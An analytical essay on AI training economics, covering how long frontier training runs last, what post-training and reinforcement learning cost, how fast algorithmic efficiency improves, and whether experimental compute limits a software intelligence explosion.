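OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of the newer H100 chips. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one had enough computing power.

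On Epoch's trend, training runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year and reach 8.6 months in May 2027. Working backwards at that rate gives about four months for February 2025, which fits the estimate for GPT-4.5, and nearly seven months for September 2026. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation.

### Why longer runs stop paying

Epoch expects the trend to end at around nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked this out for a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a deadline T. If the developer buys chips and starts at time S, and the computation that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, the run achieves

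F(S) = H₀ e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is what a dollar bought at time zero. Starting later increases the first factor and shrinks the second. The best starting time is where the slope is zero:

H₀ e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length for a run is therefore 1 divided by the rate of progress. With better chips as the only source of progress, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years. Better algorithms shorten this, because a developer usually settles the training method at the start and can't benefit from what others discover during the run. Epoch now estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, so

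g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40 a year

and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

This is a maximum run length, but the argument that retraining rules out a sudden leap depends on a minimum. Faster progress also lowers the maximum. If software progress became ten times faster, g would be 10 × 1.10 + 0.30 = 11.3 a year, and the best run would last about 32 days. A developer who kept doing nine-month runs would lose to one who waited eight months and trained with much better algorithms.

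Davidson's spreadsheets start from almost this situation, with software progress already ten times faster than in 2025. By this reasoning, the developer would already have shortened its training runs to about a month, so his results for a 30-day initial run look more relevant than his results for a 100-day one. This would not hold if progress sped up so suddenly that the last long run was already under way.

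Developers also lose little by training for less time. In this model, a run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the maximum. At today's rate of progress, a 90-day run achieves about two thirds of what an 8.6-month run ending on the same day would. Under the power law for prediction error, with the earlier illustrative exponent of 0.05, the shorter run's error would be only about 2% higher.

However, the model describes developers' choices poorly. In 2023, Harvard students working with Epoch researchers checked it against 95 training runs and published the results on the forum LessWrong. The chips in those runs were on average two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computation developers got for their money. Developers who accepted shorter runs didn't get better chips in return, although the model implies they should. New chips appear only every year or two, so waiting a few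 months usually gains nothing, and developers can keep using their chips after a run ends. The team concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model did not describe past decisions.

Even so, the longest run in the data took six months, exceeding only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. An Epoch researcher later said that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but that he still expected a limit of about a year to hold. The 8.6-month figure is therefore best read as a reason to doubt that runs will last much longer than a year. The 32-day figure is less reliable because it depends on developers responding to progress in a way that did not show up in the 2023 test.

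Two exceptions make run length still more flexible. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents a small share of a cloud company's chips has reason to wait until near the deadline and then train briefly on many more chips. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers save copies of a model during training and can resume training from a saved copy on better hardware, or even with a better learning method. A developer who can change methods midway has less reason to finish one run before starting another. *AI 2027* describes continual training of this kind.

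### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost

The clearest comparison between pretraining and reinforcement learning comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built its reasoning model R1 on the pretrained version of an earlier model, V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which works out at 54 days. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total.

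DeepSeek first trained a trial version of R1, called R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, which took 198 hours on 512 chips. R1 itself then took about 80 hours on the same chips. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the total, including the creation of training examples, at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, about 5% of the total for V3. An earlier outside estimate, in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, was about $1 million, more than three times too high, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates for companies that disclose nothing.

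Fine-tuning can be far cheaper. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a published model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. This took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

The table also includes Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes its reasoning phase. The FLOP figure for V3 comes from a calculation in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), and the rough cost for GPT-4.5 comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

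| Model and stage | Chips | Time | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, final run | 40,000–100,000 | 90–165 days | not given | about $200 million or more |
| GPT-4, final run | about 25,000 | 90–100 days | about 2 × 10^25 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 2,048 | 54 days | about 3 × 10^24 | $5.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training | 512 | 12 days | about 10^23 | $0.29 million |
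| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, reasoning phase | not given | 140,000 chip-hours | about 10^23 | about $0.3 million |
| s1, fine-tuning | 16 | 26 minutes | under 3 × 10^19 | tens of dollars |

The FLOP figure for R1 assumes that its chips worked at about the same rate as Nvidia's, and the s1 figure is the most that 16 chips could do in 26 minutes at 10^15 FLOP per second each. The cost for Nemotron assumes $2 a chip-hour, as DeepSeek's figures do. The DeepSeek costs exclude earlier research, such as the trials on a smaller model that gave the company the confidence to train R1.

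Reinforcement learning cost little in early 2025 partly because developers had only just begun to use it on this scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with only 8 billion weights, in a project that used over 400,000 chip-hours altogether. xAI went much further in July 2025, saying it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* repeats xAI's claim that it did this at "pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips.

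If xAI's claim is correct, reinforcement learning alone for Grok 4 was as large as a frontier training run. Most reasoning phases at the time took 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, according to The Decoder, while Grok 3 took more than 10^26 in total. But xAI gave only a ratio, not the amount of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* also warns that "reasoning training" has no agreed meaning, because some developers also rely heavily on ordinary fine-tuning.

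Reinforcement learning may also take longer as tasks get longer, because a model has to finish a task before anyone can grade it, and harder tasks take more time and computation to finish (Goedecke, *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*). By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero went through more than 8,000 training steps in 198 hours, or under 90 seconds per step. If every step had to wait for an hour-long attempt at a research task, 8,000 steps would take eleven months. Extra chips would let the model make more attempts at once but would not shorten any of them.

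Developers can avoid some of this waiting by updating the model while other attempts are still under way, or by having it learn more from each attempt so that training takes fewer steps. Goedecke starts from the premise that progress had not slowed as much as this reasoning would imply. Still, learning from long tasks is more likely than pretraining to set a minimum cycle length, because the delay comes from the task itself.

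### Why GPT-5 probably took less computing than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training, in which a model learns, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

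Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. New methods then made it useful to do more post-training, and Epoch estimates that models could reach the same performance with only about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, the cost of pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

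Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science questions and competition mathematics without much more training compute.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through practice tasks. The company would also have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks, and it had little time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. So, according to Epoch, it took a smaller model and did as much post-training on it as it could. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development still rose, because experiments also use chips.

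Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He didn't expect anyone to pretrain a model on that scale before 2027. This supports the claim that large pretraining runs are too expensive to repeat often, but not that progress has to wait for them, since OpenAI overtook its own largest model with a smaller one.

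GPT-5 is also evidence that better algorithms can offset the cost of retraining. It is weaker evidence that they can make retraining faster, because OpenAI needed months of experiments to use the new methods well, and no one has shown that GPT-5's training run was short.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to use post-training on larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led its index of overall capability by September 2026, with 166 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's 162. Astra's lead can't confirm the prediction, because a model can score better with less training compute, as happened with GPT-5.

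### How much one base model can still gain

If post-training could keep improving one pretrained model, known as the base model, self-improvement would rarely have to wait for pretraining. After about twelve days of post-training, R1 solved 80% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek had already taught V3 some reasoning by having it imitate a model from the R1 series, so the gain over the base model before any post-training was probably larger.

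The gains were uneven. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, R1 went from beating 59% of human competitors to beating 96%. Its score on a test of fixing bugs in real software rose only from 42% to 49%, and it got slightly worse at following formatting instructions and at answering a set of factual questions in Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the small gain in bug fixing to having very little training data of that kind. The bug-fixing result is probably a better guide to how much this kind of post-training would help with AI research, because much of that research lacks the automatic checks that contest problems come with.

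The s1 experiment produced an even larger gain for its cost. Its 26 minutes of fine-tuning raised the base model's AIME score from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Muennighoff and colleagues then made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and it solved 17. But the worked solutions they used for fine-tuning came from Google's Gemini, a stronger reasoning model that solved 18. A frontier model has no stronger model to copy, so s1 is better evidence of how quickly others can catch up than of how quickly the leader can improve itself.

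The experiment also bears on a dispute about whether post-training creates abilities or draws out ones the base model already has. Only 54% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, and training on all 59,000 examples the team had collected brought no substantial further gain. The model seems unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from so few examples, nearly half of them wrong. More likely, it learned to use what it already knew by working for longer and checking its answers.

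Reinforcement learning offers more room for new abilities, but it has to start from problems the model sometimes gets right. In one of its smaller experiments, DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times and reinforced the answers that scored well. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, there is a 15% chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16%. When every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) models reinforcement learning as selecting among strategies, which fits the idea that it mainly draws out abilities the model already has.

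Repeated selection can still improve a model greatly. As a model masters some problems, it can begin to solve harder ones and to combine strategies that it once used separately. On the hardest of five levels in a standard set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. AlphaGo Zero used the same general method to go from random play to far beyond human ability, though it had the advantage that Go games can be scored perfectly.

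One possible test is to give the base model many more tries. Muennighoff and colleagues took the base model's most common answer from up to 64 attempts and found that it still could not match s1. This shows that fine-tuning made the model much more reliable, but the base model may still have found the right answer in a few attempts without it being the most common one. The difference between reliability and new ability may not matter much for self-improvement, since gains in reliability compound over a long piece of research.

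The larger question is when the gains run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes progress as an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is performance after training with compute C, R₀ is performance at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With invented values of 40% for the start, 80% for the ceiling and 1 for B, the model scores 60% at C_mid and 76% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds only three points.

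The ceiling is hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, fits ordinary runs about as well as the S-shaped curve. The plateau usually appears only with more compute than most researchers can afford. Predictions were reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics and less so for coding and planning. But the 2025 experiments show that larger base models had substantially higher ceilings, so a developer who reaches one model's limit has a reason to pretrain a larger one.

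Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, expects the cost to become prohibitive before then. He estimates from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers. That 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning takes a model from about 20% to 80% on the AIME, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. R1 used about a nineteenth as many chip-hours as V3. At Ord's rate, raising R1's reinforcement learning to the scale of V3's training would add about 19 points on a test of this kind. Each further 15 points would then need ten times as much compute.

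Ord's estimate assumes that training methods stay the same, but they have been improving. In the experiments on 8-billion-weight models, training design choices affected how quickly a model improved, and xAI reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency for Grok 4. Even so, reasoning compute couldn't keep growing for long at its 2025 pace. By one estimate that Epoch cites, it was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it rises from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and at that point tripling it doubles the cost of training the whole model.

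This would make part of the recent acceleration temporary. *METR time horizons*, a 2026 forum post, uses data from METR, an organisation that measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The post estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly expects a one-time gain that puts progress less than a year ahead of the longer-term trend.

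On this evidence, a developer can greatly improve a base model in days or weeks, especially at tasks that can be checked automatically, but each further gain costs more than the last. A fast takeoff through post-training alone would require AI systems to keep finding better training methods before the old ones stopped producing gains.

### Run length and the gap between releases

Release dates are easier to find than the lengths of training runs, but they don't show how long training took. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, in September 2026, with versions such as GPT-5.6 Sol in between. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 about three months later, in September. A small change in version number often means new post-training on an existing base model, though developers don't always say so.

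The gap between releases can be longer than a training run, because a developer also has to prepare data, test designs on small models, post-train the model and check that it is safe to sell. It can also be shorter, because runs can overlap. A developer that starts a four-month run every month can release a new model every month once the first is ready. But an improvement that has to be in place from the start of a run would still take at least four months to reach a finished model.

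For self-improvement, this delay matters more than how often new models appear. Monthly releases might make the generation time look like one month when it is at least four. The thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 could make it look too long, because OpenAI could use intermediate models in its own research and start using each one before selling it.

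## How fast better algorithms lower the cost of retraining

Better training methods can shorten a training run without new chips, and the faster they arrive, the less retraining slows self-improvement. Estimates of the pace range from about 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### How researchers measure the savings

Progress in algorithms is usually measured by how much less training compute people need each year to reach a fixed level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of that compute. If a level of ability took 10^25 FLOP to reach last year and takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP this year, efficiency has risen fivefold. The term is slightly misleading, because many estimates also include the effect of better training data.

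Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods just to compare the two, so most researchers work backwards from models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on a few standard collections of text. They began with the formula in which a model's prediction error falls as its number of weights N and its amount of data D grow. They then added steady progress, by treating a model published in year Y as if it had more weights and more data than it really did:

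N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the combined rate a + b. In the version that best fitted the data, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year, which later writers round to three.

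This estimate is still the standard baseline, but it covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. It also assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued could badly distort the result. Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

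### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used new experiments instead of published results. The team trained small networks with and without well-known innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the leading network design for language before the transformer, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

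The transformer itself behaved differently, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. Suppose error falls as C^(−α) under an old method and as C^(−β) under a new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. The factor f by which the new method cuts the compute bill then grows with the size of the run:

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

With made-up exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the saving is about four times larger for a run a thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. They estimate that a better rule for dividing compute between more weights and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and that everything else they counted cut it by a factor of only 2.6.

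The rate of progress therefore depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the MIT group's results as about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, though the current version of the group's own paper gives about 2.1-fold for the frontier. Both frontier figures are much less certain than the small-scale one, because the largest network in the main experiments had fewer than 30 million weights and the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude in compute to reach the frontier.

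Other estimates are higher because they cover more of the training process. In a paper from December 2025, Ho and other researchers modelled a model's ability as

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from twelve models in three generations of Meta's Llama family, then used it to work out b for other models. Epoch AI gives the result as sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on the models used to estimate k. The range is wide because k has a large effect. If two models use equal compute and one is better, halving k squares the estimated saving, so a sixfold gain becomes 36-fold.

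By February 2026, Ho's best guess was that better algorithms made training, including post-training, ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At tenfold a year, he points out, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two networks don't look that different.

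Better data may explain much of the gap. Developers now filter their data heavily and often have a stronger model write some of it. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, though that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model in the first place.

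The highest figures measure how quickly others catch up with a leader. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and each later one that reached it with less compute than any model before it. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Overall, the author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

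Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on a stronger model's answers. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. The analysis gives the example of xAI's Grok 3, which was the first to pass one of the scores. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less estimated compute, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

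Commenters on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* also pointed out that newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more computation each time they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. Still, the author and the main critic disagreed more about what to call the fall in cost than about its size. For one particular score, the author predicted a 20-fold fall over the next year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

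### A public race to train GPT-2

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these problems, because its entrants publish their code, training times and results. It grew out of work by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in May 2024 released a program that could train the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 90 minutes for $20 on eight A100 chips (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). The same job takes about 45 minutes on eight of the newer H100s. Entrants try to reach the same prediction error on eight H100s in the shortest time (Ecosyste.ms, *modded-nanogpt*).

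By January 2025 the record was down to 3 minutes. It stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over about three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 analysis by one of the MIT researchers, puts the total gain at roughly 30-fold, which implies a record of about 90 seconds.

Many separate changes produced this. Contestants adopted Muon, a better rule for adjusting the weights, and did some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. They added shortcuts between layers of the network and changed how it represents the order of words. They also limited the model to a short span of preceding text at the start of training and lengthened the span as the run went on. When the MIT researcher had Claude sort the records by type, changes to the network's design contributed most. Nearly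 all the time saved came from doing less arithmetic. Getting the chips to do the same arithmetic faster sped up training only about 1.1-fold.

A 30-fold gain in about two years is more than fivefold a year, but the contestants started from a program close to a 2019 design and could use everything researchers had published since. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is 1.6-fold a year, almost exactly what the MIT experiments imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The researcher himself calls the match "suspiciously close".

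The contest also keeps the training data fixed. If better data and better use of it are included, the researcher's estimate for the seven years rises to around 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The data part of that estimate depends on guesses about how OpenAI trained the original GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues give a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's error over the same period, or about 2.5-fold a year.

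The contest could overstate progress in general because its entrants tune their methods to one small task. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of their tricks probably won't work on larger models. But it could also understate progress, because the rules exclude the kind of changes that made the largest difference in the past, such as a new type of network or a much larger run. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests whether AI agents can reproduce the contest's records.

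### What happens to an old frontier

Suppose a developer needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach some ability for the first time. Later, somebody with a fiftieth of the computing power wants to match it with 10^25 FLOP, a figure that also serves as a legal threshold in the European Union. If efficiency rises by a factor r each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(50) / ln(r)

The wait is 3.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year and 1.7 years if they improve tenfold. The table gives the wait for each of the main estimates.

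| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years until the cost falls 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues on the MIT results, small runs | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 9.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs | Pretraining | 2.1-fold | 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.6 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess in 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 1.7 |
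| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16-fold | 1.4 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | 60-fold | 1.0 |

With chips that run continuously at 10^15 FLOP per second, the original run would take 50,000 chips 116 days. The later one would need 1,000 chips for the same time, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. The wait between them is very uncertain, since Ho's 80% range alone allows anything from one year to 5.6 years.

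The dollar cost falls even faster because chips improve too. The MIT researcher estimates that training the full-sized GPT-2 cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, while Karpathy matched it in 2024 for $672. Cheaper chips cut the cost about tenfold, and using less computation cut it about threefold. Fuller use of the chips probably accounts for the rest.

This falling cost of reaching an existing level of ability matters most for a small or hidden project. One step in the argument against a sudden leap is that long training runs need large clusters. That holds at the frontier, but for any particular level of ability it stops being true within a few years. If a fixed level of ability is dangerous, for example because it helps someone build a weapon, the number of groups who can reach it keeps growing.

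Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily let one of them leap ahead of everybody else, because a leading developer also gets those algorithms and applies them to all its chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a leader's training runs grow at that rate while efficiency triples every year. In the 3.6 years that the small project waits, the leader's runs become about 26 times as large and its algorithms 50 times as efficient. Its newest model then has the equivalent of 1,300 times as much training as the old model the small project has just matched.

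How quickly small developers catch up also depends on how widely the gains from better algorithms spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets close in on the frontier, assuming that everybody benefits from better algorithms and data. The paper acknowledges that leading companies may keep their discoveries secret, or make improvements that work only with their own models and hardware. Small developers would then catch up much more slowly, but they would still get there eventually if any progress was shared. Distillation can't take a project past the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy.

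A hidden project may not need to train a model from scratch. On Epoch AI's measure of cyber ability, the best model with freely downloadable weights is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. A group that starts from such a model pays only for further training, which costs far less than pretraining. Secrecy would then be easier than any of the waits in the table suggest, but the project would start out behind the best closed models.

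A leading developer can also use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs, as in Davidson's calculation. It could halve their length every 7.6 months if efficiency triples every year, or every 3.6 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Cutting a 90-day run to one day would take about four years at the lower rate and two at the higher one, even if every gain went into speed. In the spreadsheets, Davidson assumes that efficiency doubles every month, well beyond any frontier estimate here. Training runs will shrink that quickly only if AI systems greatly speed up the search for better algorithms.

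### Gains that need large runs

The MIT results suggest that even the slower estimates may be too optimistic for anyone with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold if training runs grew as they actually did, but only 155-fold if they stayed at 10^18 FLOP, and most of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers. A software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen with a roughly fixed stock of chips, so the 155-fold figure seems the better guide to it.

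Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the problem:

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, in suitable units. While A is below T, better algorithms make the model more capable. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. Automated researchers in this position could invent one brilliant method after another and see no benefit until somebody built more data centres.

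They might not even recognise the best methods in small tests, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some would make small models worse. Their results also show how growth in compute can look like better algorithms. If developers train ever larger models of one modern design, efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

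The main reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody had much reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and that people or AI systems working within such a limit might find them. The GPT-2 contest gives this reply some support. Its entrants cut training time 30-fold on a fixed set of chips, and the gains look similar in a model twelve times larger, with 1.5 billion weights. But many entrants were applying ideas that others had already found, and after they had cut training time 15-fold, halving it again took more than a year.

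Better data is another way around the limit. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale. Ho suggests that AI systems might be able to drive rapid progress just by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Whether those gains also depend on scale is unknown. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models, but cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and eventually harmed large ones.

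Scale dependence is a bigger problem for a hidden project than for a leading developer. A project limited to small runs might wait nearly ten years for the 50-fold saving in the example, and a legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. A leading developer already has the large clusters on which such methods are most useful. Forethought adds that every increase in compute may make new methods possible, so an explosion that began on much larger clusters than today's could find improvements that could not be predicted from past rates of progress.

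After weighing these arguments, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the need for compute rules it out. He still sees about a 15% chance of an extreme case in which automated research improves software by five orders of magnitude in a single year.

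## Whether AI research can speed up without more computers or data

Finding better algorithms requires testing ideas, and those tests use chips. The computing power used for them is called experimental compute, as distinct from that used for the final training run of a released model. If every idea must be tested on chips, a developer with a million automated researchers would soon have a long queue of untested ideas. Its progress would then depend on how fast it could buy chips, however well its AI systems thought. People who expect a software intelligence explosion reply that AI systems that think better would learn more from each test.

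### Where the chips go

Experiments and other preparatory work use far more computing power than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024. The final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their own spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year, with an estimated 22.6% going to final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, with an estimated 12.3% going to final runs. MiniMax's percentage is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training cost comes from a single model that may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million.

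The rest went to experiments, models that were never released, and generating training data. These are shares of spending. The experiments' share of the computation performed is probably smaller, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

A developer that eliminated final training runs would therefore save months but free only about a tenth of its research computing, because most of the demand for chips comes from experiments to find out what to train. This split doesn't show how much a fixed number of experiments would limit progress if the amount of thinking rose a hundredfold. That depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

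### Substitutes or complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a week and gets a hundred times as many researchers. If they can sift thousands of ideas and pick the ten most informative tests, thinking is a substitute for experiments. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, the extra researchers don't speed up progress, and thinking and experiments are complements.

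A standard formula turns this into a number, the elasticity of substitution σ:

R = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is thinking by people or AI systems, and the equal weights are for illustration. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and L rises to 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further thinking would take it past 2. With K fixed, research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

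Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can replace people with chips should respond by spending a larger share of its budget on chips. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes.

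They then estimated σ again, this time measuring the useful input by the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

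So one version allows a software intelligence explosion and the other nearly rules it out. With σ below one, an explosion would require ideas to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

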